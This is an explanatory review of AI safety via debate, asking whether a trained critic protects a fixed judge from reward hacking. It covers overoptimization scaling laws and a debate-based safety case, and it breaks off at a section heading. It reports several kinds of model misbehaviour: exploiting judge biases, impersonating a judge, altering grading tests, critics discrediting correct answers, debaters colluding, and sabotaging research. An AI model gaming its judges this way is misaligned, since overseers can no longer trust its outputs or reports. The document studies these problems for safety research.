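# Whether debate makes AI judges harder to exploit than fixed reward models

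## How a fixed judge is exploited and what debate adds

Debate is a method of training AI systems in which one model proposes an answer, another model argues against it, and a judge decides which model wins. The judge may be a person or a weaker model, and its verdict sets the reward for both sides. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) for tasks too complicated for people to judge directly.

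The usual alternative to debate is to have a single model answer and a fixed scorer grade the answer. Long training against a fixed scorer tends to teach the model tricks that raise its score, whether or not its answers improve. Supporters of debate hope that an opponent rewarded for pointing out mistakes will stop these tricks from working. Whether it does depends on how the tricks arise.

### Training against a learned score

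In reinforcement learning, a language model produces an output, something scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. A simple checker can score a sum or a computer program, but not a summary or medical advice, so developers train a second model to score those.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard way to train a language model with a reward model. Developers first fine-tune the language model on good example answers. They then sample pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people which they prefer. They use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r so that the chance of people preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function. Equal scores mean a 50 per cent chance,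 and a two-point lead means about 88 per cent. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers with higher r, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model.

A newer variant replaces the custom-built reward model with a general language model prompted to grade outputs, often against a list of criteria. In both cases, the judge is the model or person whose verdict sets the reward. A frozen judge has weights that stay the same throughout training.

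The judge's score is a proxy reward. It stands in for true quality, such as whether the answer is correct, which nobody can observe directly on the tasks that matter most. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the relation as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias term is the part of the score that comes from features the judge systematically rewards for the wrong reasons, such as length, flattery or a confident tone. A model can raise its score by increasing either true quality or the bias term, and the training algorithm can't distinguish the two. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as the stage at which the bias term grows while true quality stays the same or falls.

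Wang and colleagues planted a bias in the reward so that they could measure it separately from the clean grade. One judge produced the clean grade by scoring the answers of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, against a rubric. A second judge checked only for a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever it detected that feature. The model was trained on the total. In six of eight combinations of task and bias, the clean grade eventually levelled off or dropped while the total kept rising. Training with the bonus could leave the model worse than before training. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training on the clean grade, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

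The hacking began as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. On an instruction-following task, the model began exploiting a bonus for particular words around step 116, but a bonus for self-praise only around step 478. From the start, the words had tended to appear in good answers, while self-praise had appeared mostly in bad ones. The model probably used the words more as its answers improved, so it was already using them often when the bonus began to dominate.

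Real judges have errors that nobody planted. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found that they could predict which error a model exploits first by multiplying how often the model already produces the faulty pattern by how often the judge accepts it. Training cannot reinforce a pattern the model never produces, because that pattern never earns a reward. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore a poor guide to how safe it is to train against. In their runs, a more accurate judge was exploited more than a less accurate one because its remaining errors were ones the model was likely to find.

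A reward model that fits the preference data well can still be exploited. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, attributes this to developers first estimating the objective from data and then searching for outputs that maximise the estimate. The search moves the model toward outputs unlike those in the data and favours the ones that the estimate overrates. Some errors are nonetheless harmless. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that the effect of a reward error depends on the error, the starting model and the learning algorithm, so a count of a judge's mistakes is not enough to determine how much damage training against it will do.

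### The laws of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurements of this effect. Human labels were too expensive for plotting whole curves, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which did not influence the optimisation.

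They optimised with reinforcement learning and with best-of-N, which samples N outputs and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Best-of-N doesn't change the model's weights, but it shifts the distribution of outputs, much as training would.

Gao and colleagues compared both by measuring how far the optimised model had moved from its starting point, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the optimised model's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each output is than it was under the starting model. If a model now always gives an answer that it used to give once in a thousand tries, the divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For best-of-N, the standard formula for the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. The laws use d, the square root of the divergence.

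With R for the true reward gained over the starting model, the fitted curves were:

- best-of-N: R = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constant a determines how fast true quality rises at first, and b determines how much the proxy's errors reduce it later. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The falling part, where the proxy reward still rises while true quality drops, is overoptimization. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N form after seeing data only up to N = 1,000, and it later fit an experiment that reached N = 60,000.

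With the invented constants a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-N curve peaks at d = 2.5, where its slope, a − 2b·d, is zero. The true reward there is 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25, and the divergence is 2.5² = 6.25 nats. For large N the divergence is approximately log N − 1, so log N is about 7.25 and N is about 1,400. At d = 5, a − b·d is zero and the whole gain in true reward is lost.

| Samples (N) | KL divergence (nats) | d | True reward |
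|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| about 200 billion | 25 | 5.00 | 0 |

Ten samples deliver almost three quarters of the best possible gain, and the true reward barely changes between 100 and 60,000 samples. A developer who could see only the proxy reward would see it rise throughout. Nobody draws 200 billion samples per question, so best-of-N seldom reaches the bottom of the table. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit. Without a penalty, the divergence in the 2022 runs grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The true reward on the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gain vanishes at about 2.7 times that value. However, the constants must be fitted separately, and the formula breaks down very close to d = 0,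 where its slope is infinite.

The sample counts in the table also depend on the standard KL formula, which can be far too high. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which a model has only two equally likely answers. The formula grows without limit as samples are added, but the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, because once best-of-N almost always picks the better answer, more samples have almost no effect. The formula is more accurate for long, varied outputs.

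Scores on individual questions follow a much less regular pattern than the averages. When the model in the 2022 study was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, its best of 10 samples was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which received an even higher gold score than the sponge.

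Gao and colleagues use a taxonomy of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, to sort the possible reasons why true reward falls instead of just lagging behind the proxy. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent, well-behaved noise, selecting for a high proxy score selects partly for noise. True quality still rises in this case, but only by a fraction of the rise in the proxy, equal to true quality's share of the proxy's total variance. To explain the fall, they mainly suspect that the optimised outputs move outside the range of the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after extra length has stopped helping. They left out models that actively manipulate their scorer, because they thought their own models were too weak to do this,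 and they warned that the curves might break down for stronger models. That warning matters for any use of the laws today, because in recent single-player training at Google DeepMind, a model learned to insert comments impersonating its judge.

Several remedies had limited effect in the 2022 experiments. Larger reward models and more preference data delayed and reduced the fall in true reward. A penalty on KL divergence did little more than stop training early, since the true reward at a given divergence was the same with or without it. Larger language models gained less from optimisation because they started from a higher level, but their true reward peaked at nearly the same divergence. Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in methods that train a model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. In their experiments, runs with loose limits on divergence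 often did best after only a quarter of the data.

### How much optimisation a judge can bear

The 2022 scaling laws treat the reward model as given, so they leave open how far one can safely optimise against a model trained on a given amount of human feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) address this question in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September. They show that with M preference comparisons and a divergence budget of K nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K), so the smaller of log M and K sets the limit.

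The proof models the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve and bounds the gain in two ways. First, a model that can move only K nats from a starting point chosen without information about the rewards can gain at most σ√(2K), where σ here is the spread of the rewards. This bound reproduces the early, rising part of the Gao curve. The second bound comes from the data, since M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest. The best anyone can do is find the top answer among those compared, and the expected maximum of n draws from a bell curve grows only as √(2·log n).

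The budget K should therefore grow in step with log M. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.7 nats of further movement, whatever the size of the dataset. In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true rewards, and Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Over that range √(log M) rises from about 2.5 to 3.6, so 500 times the data should increase the gain by about 40 per cent. For the smallest proxy, with noise-free labels, the predicted form, √(log M), explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak true reward, while √M explained 80 per cent and a straight line 57 per cent. Log M without the square root explained 99.0 per cent and did slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy, so the data support slow growth more firmly than they support the exact form √(log M).

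These tests used best-of-N and a mathematical reweighting of sampled answers, without reinforcement learning or human labels. The bound is an upper limit that levels off, and it does not predict how steeply the true reward falls after its peak. On that decline, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) quantifies the loss from optimising a proxy instead of the true reward, and explains why combining several reward models reduces it.

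The most interesting part of the result for debate is its assumption that all information about quality comes from the M comparisons. Once a model has used up that information, further optimisation can't learn anything more about quality. But a critic that finds an error in the third line of a particular answer adds information from outside the dataset, so the ceiling as stated does not apply to debate. The added information may be wrong, since a critic can also invent an error.

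### The debate game

In the debate game that Irving and colleagues first described, two models see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. The judge then reads the exchange and names a winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie" here. Irving and colleagues treat this claim as something to test for each kind of task and judge.

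"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska. The judge cannot tell on its own whether somewhere better exists, but Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes two weeks. Two strong players thus pick a single line of argument, each making the moves they think give them the best chance of winning. The judge only has to follow that line to a point it can settle, without surveying all the destinations or all the arguments.

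Recent experiments use a lopsided version, in which only one side proposes an answer. The generator proposes it and the critic attacks it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compare three forms:

- Answer only. The judge reads the question and the generator's solution, and accepts or rejects it. This is the single-player baseline.
- Answer and critique. The critic reads the solution and writes an objection, and the judge reads both before deciding.
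- Answer, critique and rebuttal. The generator also gets to reply to the objection before the judge decides.

The judge gives eight sampled verdicts. If six favour the generator, the generator receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. A single model plays both roles under different prompts, and its private reasoning in each role is hidden from the judge and the other player.

The research group Arcadia Alignment uses the same three forms in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026) and points out that the answer-only form amounts to training directly on the judge's reward. To avoid the cost of training, the group uses best-of-N as a stand-in. It samples many answers and many critiques of each, then favours the critiques that weaken an answer most and the answers that hold up best against them.

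Answer-only training selects for the answer x that maximizes the judge's score J(x). With a critic, the score becomes J(x, y), where y is the critique. Training then selects for an answer that still scores well after the critic has chosen the y that lowers the score most. A false answer that would have fooled the judge on its own now has to score well against that critique too. The method's weak point is that the formula selects the critique for its effect on the score, whether or not it is true.

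Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, to measure what the extra moves add in an idealised setting. If a judge can carry out only quick checks, a single model arguing before it can establish answers that have a short, checkable proof, the class known as NP. Two perfect debaters with enough turns can establish anything in PSPACE, which includes perfect play in any board game of reasonable length and is very probably a far larger class. Irving and colleagues stress that this is an analogy, and it does not show that debate makes a judge harder to exploit. The proof assumes a judge that always rules correctly on the last, simplest claim, which excludes the errors that a trained model would look for.

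Fuller versions of debate add two kinds of move. One, the subclaim query, splits a disputed claim into smaller ones and continues the debate on one of them, until the players reach a claim that OpenAI, in presenting the method, called "simple enough for direct judging". In one example, a model states how many primes lie below a huge number and how many lie in each half of that range. Its opponent picks the half with the false count, and they repeat the process on that half until the judge only has to check whether one number is prime.

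Cross-examination lets a debater question a copy of its opponent that has no access to the later part of the debate. An opponent that changes what its words mean to suit the latest argument then risks contradicting the copy's answers.

The three simple forms include neither move, so experiments on them are evidence about adding a critic and no more.

### A frozen judge with more to read

In the main experiments, debate changes what the judge reads, but the judge stays fixed and does not learn from the arguments. Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge, and kept the judge's weights frozen both with and without a critic. Arcadia Alignment's judges were also fixed. A fixed judge can therefore still make every error at the end of training that it could make at the start, if it is given text that triggers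 the error.

Debate differs from the older remedy, in which developers collect new human preferences on the model's latest outputs and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated from their law that the final true reward rises by b·d·log k if k rounds of retraining divide the distance d evenly and the constants stay the same from round to round. Retraining changes where the reward model's errors are, so the model has to find new ones. It also needs new labels from people who can still tell good outputs from bad, and these labels are scarce when the model knows more than its overseers. A critic needs no new labels and improves as the model improves, since it is the same model or a similar one, but the judge does not improve.

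### What "harder to exploit" means

A judge is harder to exploit if its agreement with the truth decays more slowly under a given amount of optimisation. By this definition, a mediocre judge whose accuracy holds steady is harder to exploit than an excellent one whose accuracy collapses. Kenton and colleagues suggest that whether a judge stays accurate may depend more on the rate of decay than on the level of accuracy.

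To measure agreement they use mathematics problems with known answers, which they keep out of the debate training and use only to check the judge afterwards. Their yardstick is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). With TP for correct answers accepted, TN for wrong answers rejected, FP for wrong answers accepted and FN for correct answers rejected, it is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

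The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Accuracy is simpler but can hide a collapse in the judge's performance. In an invented example, 50 of 100 answers are correct early in training, and the judge accepts 45 of those and 10 of the wrong ones. It is right 85 times, and its MCC is 0.70. Later, 85 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 84 of those and 14 of the 15 wrong ones. It is still right 85 times, but it now accepts almost everything, and its MCC is 0.14.

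The coefficient falls when the generator fools the judge into accepting wrong answers, and also when the critic fools it into rejecting correct ones. These two failures affect the trained model differently, so the coefficient needs to be read together with the generator's true accuracy.

The definition refers to "a given amount of optimisation", which is hard to compare across methods. KL divergence works well within one method, but Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more of it than best-of-N for the same effect, and they advise against using it to compare methods. Training steps are no better here. Kenton and colleagues ran debate at a quarter of the baseline's learning rate to keep it stable, and only about half of each batch went toward improving the generator's solutions, so at the same step a debate run has optimised its answers much less than a baseline run.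 The reward is also an unsuitable measure, because the critic lowers it. A slower decline under debate could therefore be partly due to slower learning. It is more informative to compare runs of the same form that differ in a single setting, and to compare whole curves to see whether the generator reaches a higher accuracy before it starts exploiting the judge and whether it keeps that accuracy as training continues.

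## Three views of what an opponent does

Researchers disagree about what happens to a judge's errors when a critic is added to training. Supporters of debate expect the critic to expose exploits so often that the exploits stop earning reward. Some sceptics think the exploits will shift to cases where the critic can't or won't help the judge. Others accept that criticism helps but doubt that the critic needs training, because they think an ordinary review of the answer or a better judge would help nearly as much.

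### The opponent protects the judge

Irving and colleagues begin by ordering tasks by difficulty. On easy tasks, people can show a model what to do. On harder ones, they can only recognise success when they see it, as when a simulated robot does a backflip. On still harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the judge to notice unless someone else points it out. That criticism may also be hard to assess, and may itself be flawed. Irving and colleagues designed debate to follow this chain of criticisms to its end.

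The reward gives the critic a reason to look for real errors and report them, and a generator that expects a capable critic has less to gain from bluffing. Irving and colleagues hope that, if lies are harder to defend than to refute, both players will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player could do better by changing only its own strategy. They also hope that ordinary training can find such a state, and that the resulting models will be about as strong as models trained with no safety measures. That strength matters because a safe method has to compete with unsafe ones.

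Their main comparison is to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a superhuman game-playing program, is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can reply with its best countermove, the first copy can reply to that, and so on until the game ends and the novice only has to count the score.

Irving used Go as an example again in a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours to explain why a fixed opponent is not enough. A program trained to beat an opponent of fixed strength soon learns moves that work only against that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong player. Irving, who was once about a 1-dan amateur, noticed that his own game got worse when he played too many weak opponents. He thinks the same thing happens with any reward function of limited strength if a model optimises against it for long enough.

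He also gave two examples from American politics. As Senate majority leader, Lyndon Johnson could choose when to call a vote, so he waited until enough of his opponents had left the chamber. Robert Moses, the New York official, drafted bills with clauses that gave him new powers, and legislators noticed the clauses only after passing the bills. Both tricks depended on nobody of equal skill watching. A rival as skilled as Moses would have read the bill and foiled the trick by announcing what the clause did.

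Kenton and colleagues state the general claim more boldly, hypothesising that strong optimisation will exploit the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless training includes something to prevent this. They expect current AI systems to supply the rewards for training the next generation, which would usually leave the judge less capable than the model it judges. A critic from the new generation would not have that disadvantage. People would write the rules of the debate and audit its results instead of grading each output themselves.

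Kenton and colleagues worry that training can teach a model bad habits as well as wrong answers. For example, a coding agent might discover that it can alter the tests that grade its work. If training often rewards that kind of behaviour, the model may learn a general habit of acting as if the ends justify the means. They see preventing such habits as debate's main contribution to alignment, ahead of any training aimed directly at honesty.

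Supporters of debate do not think the critic has to be honest. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence attorney, who argues the client's side whether or not the client is guilty. Even if the critic lies, the protocol works as intended as long as the generator's answers are correct. When developers deploy the model, they keep only the generator's first response and discard the critic and any rebuttals, so the critic's lies do harm only if they change what the generator learns to answer.

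### The exploitation moves elsewhere

A false objection that convinces the judge earns the same reward as a true one, so training also pushes the critic to find errors in how the judge reads critiques. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own critics, whose critiques they had to limit in length. They also point out that the critic has the advantage of moving second. It can tailor its attack to the answer, while the generator has to write an answer that withstands any attack.

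The critic's incentive to attack correct answers grows as training makes the generator more accurate. When half of the generator's answers are wrong, the critic can earn much of its reward by finding real errors. When nine in ten are right, only a tenth of the debates contain a real error, and in the rest the critic can win only by discrediting a correct answer. A critic trained for long enough on such debates is likely to become good at discrediting correct answers.

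The comparison with Go obscures this problem, because the rules of Go always score the final position correctly, so neither player can win through persuasion. A debate judge can be wrong, and it usually stays fixed while both players improve. Irving's example of a weak opponent then applies to the judge, because two players can get better at winning before this particular judge and worse at anything else. His political examples also differ from debate before a fixed judge. He imagined people changing the rule once Johnson's trick was exposed. A fixed judge doesn't change its rules, so the critic has to expose the same trick again in every debate.

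Errors can also survive because the critic does not recognise them. If one model plays both roles, as it did for Kenton and colleagues, a mistaken belief that leads the generator into an error will often lead the critic to overlook it. The generator need not intend to deceive, since training reinforces whatever the judge accepts. A critic that does see the error gains nothing by mentioning it if the judge shares the mistake and would not believe the objection, so both players do best when their arguments fit the judge's prejudices.

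Debaters can also make arguments for false conclusions that neither side can refute. Irving told 80,000 Hours that Beth Barnes found this problem when she ran debates between people at OpenAI. A debater could win with a long, complicated argument whose flaw neither side could locate. The honest debater could say only that something seemed wrong, and the other could demand to know where the error was. Irving said that this problem still has no good solution and that it could affect any method in which a model helps to supervise itself, including methods without an opponent.

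All these routes exist even if both players try their best to win, and they may not. Kenton and colleagues accept that debate gives an accurate signal only when both sides try as hard as they can, and that models that were already misaligned could easily cooperate to fool the judge. They hope to start debate training before models are inclined to do this, and to keep that inclination from forming.

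### Criticism without the contest

Someone can accept that criticism improves verdicts and still doubt that a model has to learn to criticise by winning debates. A judge that reads an answer quickly can miss a dropped minus sign or a case the proof never covers. Any competent reviewer going through the answer line by line would catch many of those errors, and a capable model can do that without special training. The remaining errors are subtler, and a judge may not be able to tell a sound objection about them from an unsound one, so a more skilful critic may only make the judge's choice harder.

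On this view, the incentive to win is also a drawback. An untrained reviewer has no stake in the verdict, so it has less reason to invent a catastrophic flaw in a correct answer. Developers could reward a critic for accurate objections on problems with known answers, or ask the judge to list its own objections before deciding. They could also use the computing power for the judge, by letting it reason longer or take more votes. Kenton and colleagues themselves suggest that new rules in the judge's instructions might reduce the critic's tricks, which would improve the judge.

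Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, found that debate was little or no better than a lone judge at spotting sabotaged research, but they tested detection rather than training.

Supporters of debate can reply that a better judge may not exist when the model in training is the most capable one available, and that debate is appealing because judging an argument should take less ability than making it. They can also object that an untrained critic is another fixed target. If the critic habitually ignores the units in a physics answer, the generator can learn to hide its errors there, and nothing will push the critic to start checking units.

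### The lowest score as a new proxy

The earlier formula for the judge's score shows where these positions conflict. With a for the answer and c for the critique, in place of x and y, an ideal critic changes the target of training from a high J(a) to a high value of

V(a) = the lowest J(a, c) over all critiques c that the critic can find.

Irving and colleagues use the same structure in their comparison with complexity theory. Their judge outputs yes or no, and the generator wins a two-step debate if there is some answer x for which the judge outputs yes after every reply y. If the judge outputs scores instead, "some answer" becomes a maximum over answers and "every reply" becomes a minimum over replies.

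V removes many of the errors in J, but it is still a proxy reward with errors of its own. It is too high for a false answer that no available critique can discredit, and too low for a true answer that a false critique can discredit. The invented scores below show how both kinds of error matter.

| Answer | Judge alone | After the most damaging true objection | After the most damaging objection of any kind |
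|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Wrong, with a flaw the critic can find | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Wrong, with a flaw nobody can find | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

A judge working alone gives the highest score to the answer with the findable flaw. With a critic added, that answer no longer wins. The correct answer then scores highest, as supporters of debate predict, unless the generator finds the answer with the hidden flaw, which wins even against a critic that makes only true objections. If the critic instead finds a trick that lowers the correct answer's score to 0.10, even the answer with the findable flaw scores higher than the correct one.

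A stronger critic has more critiques to choose from, which can lower V(a) or leave it unchanged but never raise it, whether the answer is correct or wrong. A stronger critic can therefore reduce how much V overrates wrong answers, but can also increase how much it underrates correct ones. Limiting the critic's length has the reverse effect. As Kenton and colleagues recognise, it removes some tricks and some substantial objections, so a subtle flaw may get past the judge because the critic had no room to explain it.

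The critique-only form also cannot make the judge accept a correct answer it would have rejected on its own, because V(a) is never higher than J(a) if the critic can choose to say nothing. A rebuttal changes this, because the generator picks the reply that raises the score most. That reply can defend a correct answer against a false objection, but it can also persuade the judge to dismiss a true objection to a false answer.

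The formula also weakens the claim that debate escapes the problem of fixed rewards. If the judge is fixed and the critic always finds the most damaging critique, V is a fixed function of the answer. If the hypothesis of Kenton and colleagues is right, strong enough optimisation should find V's flaws too. Debate can still be worthwhile, since V's flaws may be much harder to find than J's. An untrained critic also gives a fixed function, J(a, c₀(a)), where c₀(a) is the critique it writes. The errors of this function include every false answer whose flaw the critic could find but usually misses. Training the critic is meant to remove those errors, so the case for an untrained critic depends on there being few of them.

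Real critics do not always find the most damaging critique, and both players keep changing during training. Irving and colleagues warned that players in an unstable training run might learn to be honest, forget how to counter dishonesty, and then lose to a dishonest strategy that reappeared by chance.

### When an exploit stops paying

A critic can deter an exploit without catching it every time. Suppose an exploit would win the judge's approval with probability e if no critic spoke, and the critic exposes it with probability p. An honest attempt would win with probability h, and the critic wrongly discredits it with probability q. If an answer always loses once the critic has exposed or discredited it, the exploit earns more than honesty when

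e(1 − p) > h(1 − q).

If the exploit fools a judge 95 per cent of the time (e = 0.95) and honest attempts win 75 per cent of the time (h = 0.75), the exploit is the better strategy without a critic. A critic that exposes the exploit 40 per cent of the time lowers its success rate to 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. If the critic also discredits 10 per cent of honest attempts, those win 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 of the time, so honesty is the better strategy. If it discredits 30 per cent, they win only 0.525 of the time, and the exploit is better again. The two strategies do equally well when the critic discredits 24 per cent of honest attempts (q = 0.24).

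The rate at which the critic must expose the exploit therefore depends on how often it discredits honest work:

| Honest attempts wrongly discredited (q) | Exposure rate needed to deter the exploit (p) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 21% |
| 10% | 29% |
| 30% | 45% |
| 50% | 61% |

This is a more exact version of the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The critic has to expose exploits more often than it discredits honest answers, and the gap has to be wide enough to offset the exploit's initial advantage with the judge. Which strategy scores higher depends on p and q only through the ratio of (1 − p) to (1 − q). A trick that works equally well against true and false answers multiplies both strategies' scores by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged, which supports the idea that a lying critic can be tolerable. However, the trick does weaken the training signal. In the example with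 q = 0.1, honesty leads by 0.105. If the critic also had a trick that discredited 95 per cent of the answers that would otherwise survive, the lead would shrink to about 0.005, and the generator would need far more debates to learn from it.

The condition also shows how an untrained critic can be better than a trained one. Suppose training raises the share of exploits the critic exposes from 40 to 60 per cent, but also raises the share of honest attempts it discredits from 10 to 50 per cent. The exploit then wins by 0.38 to 0.375, whereas it lost against the untrained critic. Improving the judge changes e and h instead. If the judge fell for the exploit 80 per cent of the time instead of 95, the critic would need to expose only 16 per cent of exploits at q = 0.1, down from 29 per cent.

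Debate works less well on hard questions, because h measures honest attempts rather than correct answers. A model that rarely solves a problem has little to gain from trying honestly. With h = 0.4 and q = 0.1, the critic would have to expose the exploit 62 per cent of the time. The incentive to cheat is therefore greatest on the tasks the model is worst at, where a critic of similar ability may also find it hardest to locate errors.

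A high average exposure rate can also mislead. Suppose there are 100 exploits, each with e = 0.95, and the critic exposes 99 of them 90 per cent of the time but the last one only 5 per cent of the time. The average exposure rate is 89 per cent, yet the last exploit still wins 90 per cent of the time and easily beats honesty. Whether training finds that exploit depends on how often the model already produces it, the factor that Lyu, Zhao and Qin identified for judges without a critic. Deterring the common exploits may therefore be enough in a short training run but not in a long one.

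### What a safety case built on debate would need

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else would have to be true before a developer could rely on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Irving is a co-author, so the list of gaps comes from people who want debate to work.

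They imagine an AI agent doing research inside an AI company. The danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. The developer trains it through debate and then has to defend four claims:

- Training has brought the players close to the best possible play.
- Under such play, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
- That fraction stays small after deployment, because debate training continues on the system's real work.
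- The errors that remain cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

In the notation above, the first claim is about whether the critic finds the most damaging critiques, and the second is about whether V ranks the right answers highest.

To support the first claim, a developer needs what Buhl and colleagues call exploration guarantees, because a model might avoid trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. For example, it might never use a good counterargument in order to keep people from learning about it. One proposed check is to freeze the generator and train the critic further. If the generator's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that neither model was holding back. Buhl and colleagues admit that they don't yet know how to obtain robust guarantees, and add that more exploration does not necessarily help when the reward is bad. A critic that explores more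 thoroughly under a faulty judge will also find more of the judge's faults.

The second claim depends on comparing debate with a procedure that would be impossible to carry out in full, in which every argument and counterargument on a question is written out and a judge assesses each line of dispute. Buhl and colleagues hypothesise that this procedure would usually give the right answer. A debate should reach the same answer by following one line chosen by strong players. The answers can differ when an argument has a flaw that neither player can find, because the complete procedure would expose the flaw and the debate would not. Buhl and colleagues therefore require a form of debate in which such arguments do not win, and they were optimistic about a new one.

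Even a debate that matched the full procedure would repeat its errors. Some truths may be known only through experience with many examples, so a player could be right but unable to argue the point step by step. The method also requires stability, meaning that small changes in the procedure's input probabilities do not change its conclusion. The proposal includes no evidence that this condition holds. In the proposed form of debate, an unstable question gets no answer, so instability would reduce usefulness more than safety.

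Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be among the hardest requirements to meet. The judge in their plan is a model that simulates people, so it can err because people are mistaken or because it simulates them inaccurately. Random mistakes should average out over training, but systematic ones will not, and a model can learn to exploit them. Testing human judges on mathematics, where the answers are known, might not show how well they would judge research questions. Buhl and colleagues suggest better tools for the judges, and rules that let a debater block types of claim that people tend to misjudge.

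Their plan also repeats the debate several times on the agent's finished paper and accepts the paper only if it passes every time. This helps when the critic misses a flaw by chance. A flaw that gets past the critic half the time, independently in each debate, survives five debates about 3 per cent of the time. But if the critic and the judge share a blind spot that hides the flaw, they will miss it in all five.

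Buhl and colleagues cannot tell where the judge fails, so they assume that every remaining error is as harmful as it could be and restrict the setting to limit the damage. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and the developer then resets the machines. With these restrictions, debate only has to make errors rare. They say that the plan does not carry over easily to settings where a few mistakes could be disastrous, and they do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument for a system's safety on this basis.

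At the ILIAD III conference in August 2026, Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI alignment, debated the separate question of whether research can close such gaps in time. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superhuman AI to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. But Irving also told 80,000 Hours that nobody can yet prove, even in a toy setting, that the methods now used to supervise ever stronger models would keep working.

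### Where the views part

Most of the disagreement comes down to a few quantities that experiments or theory could in principle settle.

- **How p and q change as the critic trains.** Supporters of debate expect the critic to get better at exposing exploits faster than it gets better at discrediting honest work. If exploitation moves to the critic, q catches up, and the generator's true accuracy should fall late in training even though it was rising earlier.
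- **Whether a trained critic outperforms an untrained one.** A fair comparison would use the same judge and a similar amount of computing power. It would also have to run long enough for the generator to learn the untrained critic's habits, since the two may look alike at first.
- **How much a better judge would achieve alone.** If exploits come mostly from careless reading, a judge that thinks for longer should remove them. If they come from the judge knowing less than the generator, extra thinking should help less, and a critic as knowledgeable as the generator should help more.
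- **Whether the judge can recognise a good objection.** A critic may find the flaw and still fail to convince the judge of it. Splitting the dispute into subclaims could help here by giving the judge something simpler to decide.
- **How often training reaches false answers whose flaws nobody can find.** A lack of reported cases says little so far. Irving has written in an online comment that the follow-up experiments on supervising stronger models were too underpowered to detect this problem.

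## Judge accuracy when generator and critic are trained together

The most direct test of whether a critic protects a fixed judge from exploitation is the August 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They trained a generator and a critic together with a weaker judge, trained a generator alone with the same judge, and tracked the judge's accuracy in each case.

### The design

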